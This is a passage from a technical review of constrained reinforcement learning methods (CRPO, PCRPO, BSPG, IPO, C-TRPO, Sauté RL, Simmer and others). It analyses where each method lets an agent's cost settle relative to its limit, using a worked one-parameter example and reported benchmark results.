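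The agent can now settle at any cost inside the band, because the combined step is zero whenever u and v point in exactly opposite directions. In the one-number example they are always opposite, so with a band from 20 to 30, an agent that starts at x = 0 stops just above 20 and one that starts at x = 8 stops just below 30. With more parameters, combined steps usually lower the cost until it reaches the lower edge, where reward steps push it up again. PCRPO can therefore end with some slack, but the slack comes from placing the lower edge of the band below d, which is much like setting a stricter limit.

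Gu, Sel and colleagues varied the band on a walking task with a limit of 40. They report that cost converged to the boundary of the band when the band was fixed at 20 on either side of the limit, and to the limit itself when the band narrowed during training. Their Hopper runs used a limit of 25 with a band from 16 to 25. PCRPO kept cost within the limit while a standard Lagrangian baseline had difficulty doing so, but nothing in the baseline's training pushed cost below 25.

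They also argue that when u and v conflict, the projected average is never shorter than the plain average. This is true if u and v have the same length, but not in general. At x = 2.5 in the example, the plain average has length 2.25 and the projected average is zero.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, extended PCRPO into ESPO, which collects more data when the gradients conflict and less when they don't. ESPO used 25–29% fewer samples than the methods they compared it with. They prove the same 1/√T rate as for CRPO. They also prove that an agent that gets below the upper edge of the band stays below it if the weights on the two gradients are suitably chosen. This rules out one kind of oscillation but doesn't determine where in or below the band the agent settles.

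Their experiment with a humanoid robot learning to stand up gives some indication of where each method's cost was relative to its limit. Out of 500 updates, CRPO made 178 for reward and 322 for cost. ESPO made 298 for reward, 199 for both and 3 for cost alone. The cost estimate determines the type of update, so CRPO's estimated cost was above its threshold in 64% of updates. ESPO's was below its band in at most 60%, because its reward updates include the first 40, when training ignored cost.

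### Steering towards the limit from both sides

A test of whether cost is within the limit gives the same answer for a policy at the limit as for one far below it, as Fan and colleagues point out. Their boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG) responds to the size and sign of the gap. Each step follows

∇J − (⟨∇J, ∇J_C⟩/‖∇J_C‖²) ∇J_C − k (J_C − d) ∇J_C/‖∇J_C‖

The first two terms are the part of the reward gradient that leaves cost unchanged to first order. The last term, with strength k, moves cost towards the limit. In the one-number example, the first two terms cancel and x changes at a rate of −k(10x − 25), so cost approaches 25 from either side without overshooting.

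Fan and colleagues prove that cost converges to d if the gradients are exact, the cost gradient never vanishes and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof does not cover the practical version, which uses PPO, noisy gradients rescaled to unit length and an estimated gap.

Fan and colleagues compared BSPG with CRPO and ESPO on the Point robot's easier goal task. BSPG earned the most reward and kept cost near the limit, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below it. CRPO did the opposite in Cartpole and Acrobot. They caution that one task does not establish a general ranking.

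### Why CRPO might settle inside the limit

A positive tolerance cannot be the cause, because it raises CRPO's threshold above the limit. Fan and colleagues do not give CRPO's tolerance in their description of the experiment, so the threshold may have been at or below d. For ESPO, a band that extends below the limit would be enough to produce slack.

Noise could explain some of it. In the example, suppose that each cost estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5.5 and that the steps are small. Reward and cost steps then balance when the estimate exceeds the threshold of 25.5 in about 36% of updates, which happens at a true cost of about 23.5. If cost steps were ten times as strong, they would be needed in only 6% of updates, and cost would settle near 17. If they were a quarter as strong, they would be needed in about two thirds of updates, and cost would settle near 28, above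 the limit. Noise can push CRPO to either side of the limit. If both kinds of step had the same length, which trust-region methods encourage, the shift in the example would disappear.

Large steps have a similar effect even without noise. With a step size of 0.1, cost in the example cycles between about 16 and 30 and averages 23, because each cost step moves the policy further than a reward step does.

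Conflicting gradients are harder to assess because the example has only one parameter. In a navigation task, a cost step might make the robot avoid hazards by moving less, and later reward steps would then have to restore its progress towards the goal. Gu, Sel and colleagues criticise CRPO for this kind of interference. A policy could also reach a local optimum inside the limit, where further reward steps would not improve it. BSPG would still push cost up there, which might lead to a better policy.

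Counting CRPO's cost steps late in training would help distinguish these explanations. CRPO would take almost no cost steps if the agent had stopped at a local optimum far below the threshold, but would keep taking them at a steady rate if noise or large steps were holding average cost down.

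## Logarithmic barriers and interior-point methods

With a logarithmic barrier, the cost settles below the limit, rather than at it as with PID controllers and augmented Lagrangians when the constraint is active. This is because the barrier's penalty grows without bound as the gap between the cost and the limit shrinks to zero. The idea comes from interior-point methods, a standard family of algorithms that approach a constrained optimum from within the permitted region.

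### The resting point of a barrier

The barrier objective is

J + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

where t is a positive number that the designer chooses. Its gradient in the policy parameters is

∇J − [1 / (t(d − J_C))] ∇J_C

This is the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian with an implied multiplier of λ = 1/(t × slack). The policy stops changing where ∇J = λ∇J_C, and rearranging the multiplier gives

slack = 1/(tλ)

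The slack is positive for any finite t. In the one-number example, the resting point solves slack² + 55 × slack = 100/t.

| t | Cost | Slack | Implied λ | Reward | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.9 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 16.83 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 1.76 | 0.57 | 15.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 0.69 | 7.91 | 8.96 |

With exact gradients and small steps, cost rises to these values from below and never overshoots. The implied multiplier depends only on the current cost, so it has no running sum that could lag behind. The barrier resembles proportional control without an integral term, except that it leaves cost below the limit instead of above it.

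### What t controls

The last column of the table is always slightly below 1/t. Let π_t be the barrier's resting policy and λ_t its implied multiplier. If π_t maximises the Lagrangian at λ_t, then for the best permitted policy π*,

J(π*) ≤ J(π*) − λ_t(J_C(π*) − d) ≤ J(π_t) + λ_t × slack = J(π_t) + 1/t

So t limits how much reward the agent can lose. The slack also depends on λ, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A slack of 5 in the example requires t = 1/3, but the designer would need to know the reward and cost functions to find that value. The scale of the rewards matters too, as it does for PID gains. If every reward were ten times larger, the same t would leave about a tenth of the slack.

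The barrier also lowers cost when the agent would stay under the limit anyway. With a limit of 100 and t = 1, the agent in the example settles at a cost of 75.9 instead of 80. It loses only 0.09 of reward, because reward is almost flat between those costs.

Classical interior-point methods solve the problem for a small t, then raise t in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. In the example, cost would rise from 10.6 to 23.2 to 24.9 over the three values of t. If t keeps growing, cost ends at the limit, so t must stop growing to leave a lasting margin.

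### IPO

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applied the barrier to deep reinforcement learning. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic term for each constraint to PPO's clipped objective and takes ordinary gradient steps on the sum.

*IPO: Interior-point Policy Optimization under Constraints* proves that the gap between the best value the constraints allow and the value IPO reaches is at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. The proof finds a point where the gradient is zero and treats it as a maximum of the Lagrangian. This is valid for a concave problem, such as a tabular problem written in occupancy measures, but a neural policy can have a zero gradient at a local optimum that is not the global one. The theorem also bounds the gap in PPO's clipped objective, which only approximates the true reward.

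Liu, Ding and Liu observed that convergence slowed as t increased. Reward and cost both rose with t, so they suggest choosing it by binary search. In practice they usually start with t equal to the largest discounted reward the task offers, which in the example would give t = 32 and a slack of only 0.06. This rule is also too sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten would raise both t and λ tenfold and cut the slack by a factor of about 100.

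They compared IPO with a method that learns a multiplier and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which looks for the best step that satisfies both a trust region and the estimated cost limit. In one task, a Point robot collects apples while avoiding bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs on average. In another, the robot runs around a circle without leaving a safe zone, and in the third, a two-legged HalfCheetah runs under a speed limit. Averaged over ten runs, IPO earned more reward than CPO at lower cost. The learned multiplier matched IPO on the apple task but varied more during training. With the same starting value and learning rate, it did poorly on the circle task.

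The clearest evidence of slack comes from a run with the bomb limit raised to 1. CPO and IPO both earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. CPO's cost rose from about 0.8 at the start to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. As in the example with a limit of 100, the barrier kept lowering cost even though the limit hardly restricted reward.

The same run raises the question of how IPO could start in the main experiment. If an untrained policy collects about 0.8 bombs, it starts far above the limit of 0.1, where the logarithm is undefined. Belouadah and colleagues list the need for a starting policy that meets the limit among IPO's drawbacks, and IPO's published algorithm has no step for handling one that doesn't. A designer could first train the agent only to lower its cost, but the agent could still violate the limit during that stage.

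*CLARA* (2021), by the same researchers, applies the method to resource allocation in mobile networks. It replaces PPO's objective with TRPO's, proves a guarantee of policy improvement that IPO lacked, and makes t adaptive.

### How a policy gets past the barrier

A gradient step can cross the limit even though the barrier is infinitely high there. In the example with t = 20, the slope of the barrier objective at a cost of 24.5 is 4.55. With a step size of 0.02, the update adds 0.091 to x and raises the cost to 25.4, which is over the limit.

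A larger t makes such jumps more likely because the barrier then rises over a shorter distance. Near the resting point, the curvature of the objective is about 608 for t = 20, 33 for t = 1 and 6 for t = 0.1. Gradient steps are stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, which is about 0.003, 0.06 and 0.34 respectively. A t large enough to lose little reward therefore requires very small steps.

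When cost exceeds the limit, the formula for the implied multiplier gives a negative value, which would reward the agent for raising cost further. At a cost of 25.4 and t = 20, for example, the multiplier is about −0.12. An implementation has to use a different formula above the limit.

Sampling errors cause the same problem even without a jump. The policy may be within the limit while its measured cost is above it, or the reverse. If the batch average has a standard deviation of 5.5, as before, a slack of 0.09 gives almost no protection. A slack of two standard deviations requires t = 0.14 in the example and gives up 6.7 of the 16.9 available reward.

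### What OmniSafe's code does

The version of IPO in OmniSafe does not compute a logarithm. It takes the average episode cost from its training log and sets

penalty = κ / (d − J_C)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. κ plays the part of 1/t. If the result is negative or exceeds a preset maximum, the code uses the maximum instead. It then combines the estimated advantages of each action for reward and cost (how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average) as

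(reward advantage − penalty × cost advantage) / (1 + penalty)

The formula in *Penalty Function Algorithms*, part of OmniSafe's documentation, leaves out the maximum, which sets the penalty above the limit. That penalty is constant, however large the violation. If it is below the correct multiplier, cost settles over the limit, as with any fixed penalty that is too small. In the example, with a maximum above 0.55, exact cost measurements and small steps, the code settles at the same point as the barrier.

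Noise changes this considerably. Suppose κ is 0.05 (t = 20) and the measured cost again has a standard deviation of 5.5. Most measurements below the limit then produce almost no penalty, and every measurement above it produces the maximum, so the barrier acts much like CRPO's switch. In the example, average cost settles near 27 with a maximum penalty of 1 and near 23 with a maximum of 10, although it would settle at 24.9 without noise.

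IPO finished above the cost limit in eight of the nine tasks that Belouadah and colleagues ran in OmniSafe. A low maximum on the penalty could have caused this, but they list only a "penalty factor" of 10, which could mean either κ or the maximum. Large policy steps or biased cost estimates could also have caused it.

### Staying inside the limit throughout training

A log barrier can keep the agent within the cost limit during training if the agent measures cost accurately enough and makes smaller policy updates near the limit. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) prove this for LB-SGD, a log-barrier algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues had developed for general optimisation.

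At each update, LB-SGD runs a batch of episodes and computes two cautious estimates: a lower confidence bound a on the slack, and an upper confidence bound b on how steeply the slack changes in the direction of the step. With M as a bound on the curvature of the reward and cost functions, the length of the step is at most

a / (√(Ma) + 2b)

A step of length ℓ reduces the slack by at most bℓ + Mℓ²/2, which is at most a/2 for this choice of ℓ. A single step therefore uses no more than half of the slack if the confidence bounds hold. In the example, where cost is linear, an agent at a cost of zero could raise cost to at most 12.5 in the first step and 18.75 in the second. A second rule also shortens steps near the limit so that each one improves the barrier objective.

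The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The agent starts from a known policy with positive slack.
- Close to the limit, some change in the parameters always increases the slack at a minimum rate. Without this, the policy could come exponentially close to the limit, and measuring its slack would take an enormous number of samples.
- The policy's action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and the policy stays random enough to explore. Softmax policies fail this second condition as they approach certainty about each action, so their parameters must stay within a bounded region.
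- The policy class is rich enough to approximate the relevant advantage functions. Any shortfall adds a permanent error to the reward bound.

Under these conditions, every policy during training has, with high probability, slack of at least a constant times 1/t. This guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. The final policy's reward is also close to the best reward achievable within the limit.

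The minimum rate in the second assumption sets a lower bound on the slack at the resting point. If the reward gradient has length at most L and some direction lowers cost at a rate of at least r, the implied multiplier λ of a single constraint is at most L/r. Since slack = 1/(tλ), the slack at rest is at least r/(tL). Ni and Kamgarpour's bound has this form when 1/t is small.

Staying safe during training takes a lot of data. Estimating the barrier's gradient to a given accuracy takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/slack⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many. Reaching an error of about ε takes a total number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. A comparable method that only keeps the average violation over training at zero needs about 1/ε⁴. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration.

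LB-SGD trained an agent in a six-by-six grid world to reach a goal while limiting its time in two marked areas. With 1/t = 0.01 and 3,000 episodes per update, the policy stayed within both limits and was about 0.02 from the boundary after 4,000 updates, or 12 million episodes. The proof establishes that the policy stays within the limits, but the slack it guarantees is much smaller than 0.02. With two constraints and these settings, the constant in the theorem is at most 0.005, so the guaranteed slack is at most 0.00005, which is too small to be useful.

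In the grid world, IPO also stayed within the limits, converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best reward. But Ni and Kamgarpour had to choose its fixed step size by hand, and larger steps could violate the limits. In a real system, finding a safe step size by trial and error would risk violations. LB-SGD calculated its step sizes from the data, but it still needed bounds on the policy's smoothness. Nobody has shown that its sample requirements are practical for a robot with a large neural policy.

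### C-TRPO puts the barrier in the trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, object to barrier penalties because the penalties change the optimum. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), leaves the reward objective unchanged and uses the barrier to limit the size of each step.

TRPO allows a new policy only if its divergence from the current one, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, is at most some δ. C-TRPO adds a second term to the divergence. If the current slack is s_k and the new policy's slack is s, the term is β times

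φ(s) − φ(s_k) − φ′(s_k)(s − s_k)

where φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep at zero slack, and β sets the strength. With φ(s) = −log s, this equals s/s_k − 1 − log(s/s_k). It is zero if the slack stays the same and infinite if the slack disappears. It depends only on the ratio s/s_k, so each update can use up at most a fixed fraction of whatever slack remains.

The barrier therefore slows the approach to the limit without pushing back against a policy that has stopped moving. For small steps, C-TRPO follows

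(G + βφ″(s) ∇J_C∇J_Cᵀ) θ̇ = ∇J

where G is TRPO's usual measure of distance between policies. The added matrix has the same form as the friction from a proportional term. Here it resists movement that changes cost, and the resistance becomes infinite at the limit, while movement that leaves cost alone is unaffected.

In the one-number example, suppose G and β are both 1, t is now training time, and φ(s) = s log s, which Milosevic and colleagues chose for their experiments. If training starts at x = 0, cost reaches 24 at t = 5.6, 24.9 at t = 9.7 and 24.99 at t = 13.9. It keeps approaching 25 but never crosses it. With the logarithmic φ, cost rises more slowly near the end and reaches 24.9 only at t = 18. With IPO and a barrier parameter of 1, cost would stop at 23.2, however long the agent trained.

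Milosevic and colleagues prove the general version for continuous-time updates with exact gradients and policies flexible enough to represent every option. An agent that starts inside the limit stays inside, and its reward converges to the best permitted reward. If the constraint is active, cost must therefore converge to d. C-TRPO's slack is temporary and comes from moving slowly, whereas IPO's remains after it converges. If several policies are equally good, C-TRPO converges to one that puts as few costs as possible exactly at their limits, so it doesn't use up budget without gaining reward.

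### Recovery steps and measured slack

The practical algorithm has to estimate the new policy's cost from data collected under the old one, so the policy can still end up over the limit. Also, when φ is s log s, the estimated barrier term at the limit is βs_k instead of infinite. Once the slack is below δ/β, a step is allowed to reach the estimated limit if it changes the action probabilities little enough.

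When measured cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO switches to steps that only lower cost, as CRPO does. It resumes reward updates once cost falls to a set fraction of the limit. The experiments used 80%, so with a limit of 25, cost must fall to 20 or less. Milosevic and colleagues introduced this gap because the agent could otherwise get stuck at the boundary.

The C-TRPO paper compares the method with nine others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. It measures safety during training by adding up all the violations, as Stooke and colleagues did. C-TRPO ended within the limit on average and earned about as much reward as the leading methods, with a clearly lower total violation than the other high-reward methods. P3O had an even lower total, but it finished far below the limit and earned less. Values of β up to 1 did not reduce reward in most tasks, while higher values did.

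Milosevic and colleagues attribute the improvement over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillation around the limit. Their ablations show that both the modified trust region and the recovery gap reduced violations. The recovery gap may also explain why C-TRPO finished below the limit of 25 in six of the nine tasks that Belouadah and colleagues ran, even though in theory it should settle at the limit. After every measured violation, the algorithm lowers cost to 20, and the modified trust region then slows its return. If this explanation is right, how far cost stays below the limit depends on how often noise triggers a recovery, and more accurate cost estimates would bring it closer to the limit.

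## Safety budgets carried in the agent's state

A logarithmic barrier can keep the average cost below the limit, but single episodes can still exceed it. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented", aims to keep every episode within the limit. It gives the agent a safety budget at the start of each episode, includes the remaining budget in the agent's observations, and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty once its costs exceed the budget.

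### How the budget works

Let z be the remaining budget. It starts at z₀ = d and changes after each step according to

z_{t+1} = (z_t − cost at step t) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. All of the experiments with Sauté set γ_c to 1, so z simply falls by the cost of each step. The policy chooses its action from both the ordinary state and z, and the reward becomes

r if z ≥ 0

−n if z < 0

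where n is a fixed number that the designer chooses. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover within the episode. Keeping the episode's total cost within d is therefore the same as keeping z at or above zero at every step. Wachi and colleagues put this another way: no step may cost more than the budget that remains.

Sauté changes only the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train on it. Sootla and colleagues used it with PPO, TRPO, soft actor-critic and two methods that learn a model of the environment. Sauté has no multiplier to learn, so it avoids the lagging running sum that makes the standard Lagrangian method oscillate. Noise and large policy updates can still make cost fluctuate.

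### A limit on every episode

Sauté also replaces the average constraint J_C ≤ d with an almost-sure one, so the mean cost must be below the limit if costs vary at all between episodes.

Suppose the cost in the one-number example randomly rises or falls by 5 after the agent has chosen x. An average limit of 25 still allows x = 2.5, although half of the episodes then cost 30. An almost-sure limit requires 10x + 5 ≤ 25, so x falls to 2, the mean cost falls to 20 and the reward falls from 16.9 to 14. Without the noise, the agent would choose x = 2.5 and use the whole budget in every episode.

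Observing z lets the agent recover some of the lost reward. In a two-part version of the example, each half of the episode has its own speed, half of the original reward and cost, and its own random ±2.5 added to the cost. An agent that can't see the remaining budget has to use x = 2 in both halves, while one that can see it does best with 2.25 in the first half, then 1.75 if the random term raised the cost or 2.75 if it lowered it. No episode's cost exceeds 25, but mean cost rises to 22.5 and reward to 15.4. The remaining gap of 2.5 between mean cost and the limit covers only the noise that comes after the agent's last decision.

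### What a finite penalty guarantees

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and expected discounted future value. Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n, Sauté's modified problem satisfies this equation if rewards are bounded and mild continuity conditions hold. The best policy then needs only the current state and the remaining budget.

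The safety guarantee applies only when the penalty is infinite. If an optimal policy with a finite value exists in that case, it stays within the budget with probability one and earns as much reward as any other policy that does. As the penalty n grows, the optimal values of the finite-penalty problems converge to that of the infinite-penalty problem. With a finite n, the best policy may still accept a small risk of overspending in return for more reward. If the noise in the example had no upper bound, every choice of x would sometimes break the limit, so no policy could satisfy the constraint.

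A simplified version of the noisy example shows what can happen if the penalty is too small. In this version, an agent that exceeds its budget keeps the reward it has earned but receives a fixed penalty, which stands for the penalties over the rest of the episode. The best choice is x = 2 if this penalty is above 18 and x = 8 if it is below 18. Mean cost at x = 8 is 80, but once the agent is certain to receive the penalty, further cost does not increase it.

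In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with a penalty that grows with cost. Their agent observes the cost accumulated so far and receives its ordinary reward, but if an episode's total cost exceeds the limit, it loses a fixed weight λ times that total. In the noisy example, any λ above about 0.31 gives x = 2. With λ between 0.25 and 0.31, the agent chooses x = 3 and exceeds the limit in half of its episodes.

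Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of overspending is at most α if

λ ≥ (best unconstrained reward − best reward with no overspending) / (αd)

To limit the chance of overspending to 1% in the example, this requires λ ≥ 18/(0.01 × 25) = 72, although λ = 0.32 is enough to prevent all overspending. A second theorem gives a λ that keeps average cost within the limit. That λ becomes infinite if some policy can spend exactly the full budget in every episode, as one can in the example without noise.

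### Results on pendulums and a robot arm

Sootla and colleagues first tested Sauté on a pendulum that had to swing upright while avoiding a range of angles on one side, with a budget of 30. They trained five agents per method and tested each for 100 episodes. The Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic never exceeded the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes did. The two model-based methods also stayed within the budget but lost some reward. However, 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, so the test can't confirm safety with probability one.

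In the second task, balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40, higher reward tended to bring higher cost. Agents trained with Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by acting cautiously from some starting positions and recklessly from others. Sauté TRPO performed best overall but used most of its budget: its mean cost was about 38, and 95% of episodes had a cost of about 39.5 or less. Enforcing a limit almost surely therefore doesn't necessarily keep an agent far from it.

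These costs hardly depended on n, with means ranging from 37.6 to 38.4 between n = 0 and n = 100,000. Even n = 0 deters the agent from exceeding the budget here, because the agent would lose the positive reward it otherwise earns. Mean reward varied more, from 72 at n = 10 to 84 at n = 1,000. The largest values of n produced more outliers in both reward and cost, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in this task are between 0 and 1.

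They also tested an agent that couldn't observe z. On the double pendulum, it used much less of the budget and earned less reward, as in the two-half example. On the swing-up task, removing z made little difference, probably because every episode started from nearly the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate.

Because the budget is an input to the policy, a designer can change it after training. When tested with budgets of 40 and 80, double-pendulum agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well as agents trained for those budgets, apart from some outliers. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably.

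The third task was to move a robot arm while avoiding an unsafe region, with a budget of 10. Sauté TRPO had a mean cost of 4.5 and a 99% quantile of 9.1, compared with 5.7 and 10.9 for the PID method. Its reward was slightly lower than every other method's. The Lagrangian methods had not converged, so their measured costs are weak evidence of their costs at convergence.

### One hazard in front of the goal

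The most striking results come from Safety Gym's Point and Car robots in a modified goal task, which has one large hazard near the goal instead of randomly placed hazards. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position so that the task could always be solved safely. They set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was 20 for the Point robot and, judging by the table below, about 20 for the Car.

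| Method, Car robot | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of episodes | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

These figures come from training episodes. The results for the Point robot are similar, with a mean cost of 0.19 for Sauté and 18.2 for the PID method.

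The budget makes this comparison uneven. Unconstrained TRPO already had an average cost of about 20, so an average limit of 20 gave the PID controller almost nothing to correct. The large difference in the upper quantiles comes from the kind of constraint and is weak evidence of how well a PID controller enforces an average limit. Sootla and colleagues also note that the two methods solve different problems. They tuned Sauté TRPO for these tasks but used default settings for Lagrangian TRPO and CPO.

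Sauté used only about 1% of its budget, probably because of the task's layout. The quantiles suggest that driving through the hazard incurs a cost of around 50 and going around it incurs none. An average limit of 20 would therefore let the robot drive through in two episodes out of five, but a budget of 20 per episode almost always rules this out, and the robot has little use for the budget on the detour. On the double pendulum, where an agent can use its budget in small amounts, Sauté used about 95% of it.

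Sauté did not eliminate violations. The 99% quantile implies that at most 1% of the Car's episodes had any cost, so with a mean of 0.22, the average cost of those episodes must be at least 22, which is above the budget. Sootla and colleagues report a few such outliers. They also found that most test episodes earned as much reward as under Lagrangian TRPO, but the average was lower because the robot put safety ahead of the task in a few episodes.

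### Training and overspent episodes

Sauté does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding its safety budget. Wachi and colleagues therefore class the method as safe only after convergence. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that an almost-sure constraint can also be more cautious than a task requires. If d is meant to limit the average cost over many episodes, keeping every episode within d can sacrifice reward unnecessarily.

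The reward formula also removes the agent's incentive to avoid further harm once the budget runs out, because the agent then receives −n at each step whatever it does. A robot that exceeds its budget at step 300 of a 1,000-step episode could drive through hazards for the remaining 700 steps without any extra penalty. Jiang and colleagues penalize each additional cost, which preserves the incentive.

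However, the penalty's starting value and minimum have to be tuned for each environment, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. The penalty starts high and falls by 5% whenever the highest-cost episode in a recent batch stays under the limit, until it reaches the minimum. It never rises again, so it can't oscillate, but if the minimum is too low, the penalty becomes too weak a deterrent. In a grid world with an average cost limit of 2, where each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to the cost, their agents met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A penalty of 0.001 worked little better than none.

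### Simmer raises the budget gradually

Simmer aims to reduce violations during training by starting with a small budget and raising it towards the final one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training (*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, 2022). Because the policy observes its budget, it can keep what it learned under one budget when training moves to the next.

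The simplest version follows a fixed schedule. A second version adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral controller. After each epoch it computes

e = scheduled budget − measured cost

change in budget = K_P e + K_I × (sum of recent values of e)

and limits the size of the change. The budget rises when measured cost is well below the schedule and falls when cost is above it. For an almost-sure constraint, the measured cost is that of the most expensive episode in the epoch.

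The third version uses Q-learning to decide whether to lower the budget by one level, keep it or raise it. Q-learning estimates the long-term value of each choice. If cost is well above the current level, lowering the budget earns a reward of 2 and the other choices earn −1. If cost is well below that level, raising the budget earns 2, keeping it earns 1 and lowering it earns −1. If cost is near that level, lowering the budget earns −1 and the other choices earn 1.

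These controllers can make the budget unstable. In tests by Sootla and colleagues, a large K_I caused abrupt changes and then left the controller stuck at its maximum adjustment, unable to respond to violations. The Q-learning version switched too often between neighbouring budgets when the measured costs were not smoothed. With suitable settings, both versions produced fewer violating episodes on the pendulum task than a fixed budget did. An initial burst of violations remained, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable when the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment.

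Sootla and colleagues also added the remaining budget to the observations of agents with an ordinary average limit. On the pendulum task, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging without the budget but almost never exceeded the average limit with it, using the same settings. On the goal task with one large hazard, adding the budget also made the PID method's training more stable. They argue that the best policy needs this information, but under an average limit, a randomised policy that observes only the state and the time step can already be optimal. The improvement more likely comes from easier learning, since the agent can link each cost to the budget it uses up.

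On the standard Safety Gym tasks, they combined the PID method with a fixed schedule that raised the average limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

| Task | Final cost: Simmer | PID alone | Cost per 1,000 steps over training: Simmer | PID alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 24.6 | 25.6 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| Point, button | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| Point, push | 25.9 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
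| Car, goal | 25.3 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| Car, button | 26.0 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| Car, push | 17.6 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Simmer lowered cost during training by about 30%, but final costs were similar and mostly close to 25. If each of the four limits applied for the same length of time, their average would be 17.5, which is close to Simmer's cost over training in five of the six tasks. The PID controller seems to have kept cost near each limit in turn, so the reduction came from the stricter limits early in training. Any margin below the final limit disappears once the schedule reaches 25. Rewards were similar in most tasks, though Simmer earned less on the Car's goal task (24.0 compared with 27.5).

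### The multiplier as part of the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrange multiplier λ to the agent's state. The method trains one policy on many values of λ, so that the policy learns the best response to each. After training, λ still follows the standard update and the policy responds to its current value, so the method uses the oscillation instead of trying to remove it.

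Their main example shows why this can be necessary. An agent moves between a central location and two sites, and must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much time as possible at the centre. From the centre it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. The best policy always picks between its two options at random with equal probability. No fixed pair of multipliers, one for each site, leads to this policy. If both are below 1, the agent spends half of its time at the centre. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at the corresponding site forever. If both are 1, every policy is equally good. The linear version of the one-number example had the same difficulty.

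When the multipliers keep changing, the agent switches between these extreme policies and spends the right share of time in each place. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one if some policy exceeds every requirement and the measured rewards are bounded and unbiased. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far the measured quantities can be from their targets.

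Training on many multipliers in advance also shortens the lag. In the site example, the policy trained this way switched at once when a multiplier crossed 1, while an ordinary method that updated the policy and multipliers together took about 8,000 episodes to switch because it had to relearn the right response. The multiplier kept rising during those episodes, which made the temporary violation larger.

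The guarantee "with probability one" is weaker here than in Sauté. It applies to the average over one endless run, so a long stretch of violation is allowed if the agent later brings the average back within the limit. When the constraint is active, the long-run average cost still settles at the limit. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements, and the average time in each region was well above the minimum. That test offered no other reward, so the agent gave up nothing by exceeding the requirements.

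### Tracking accumulated violation

In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapted the idea behind Sauté to tasks that never restart. Their added state z begins at zero, rises when cost is above its allowed average and falls when cost is below it. The agent's reward at each step becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(next z)

where Φ is zero for negative z, equals Λz²/(2W) between 0 and W, and continues as a straight line with slope Λ above W. Λ and W are constants. The agent loses reward when it adds to an accumulated violation and gains reward when it reduces one. The penalty per unit of violation never exceeds Λ, whereas Sauté's theory requires an infinite penalty.

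For small changes in z, each extra unit of cost is penalized by about Λz/W, until the penalty reaches its cap. Since z is the sum of past violations, this is integral control again, with K_I = Λ/W. But here the policy observes the sum and can plan for how its actions will change it. The reward function also stays the same throughout training. According to Yu and colleagues, a changing multiplier would also change the value estimates, which weakens the guarantees they can prove for primal-dual methods.

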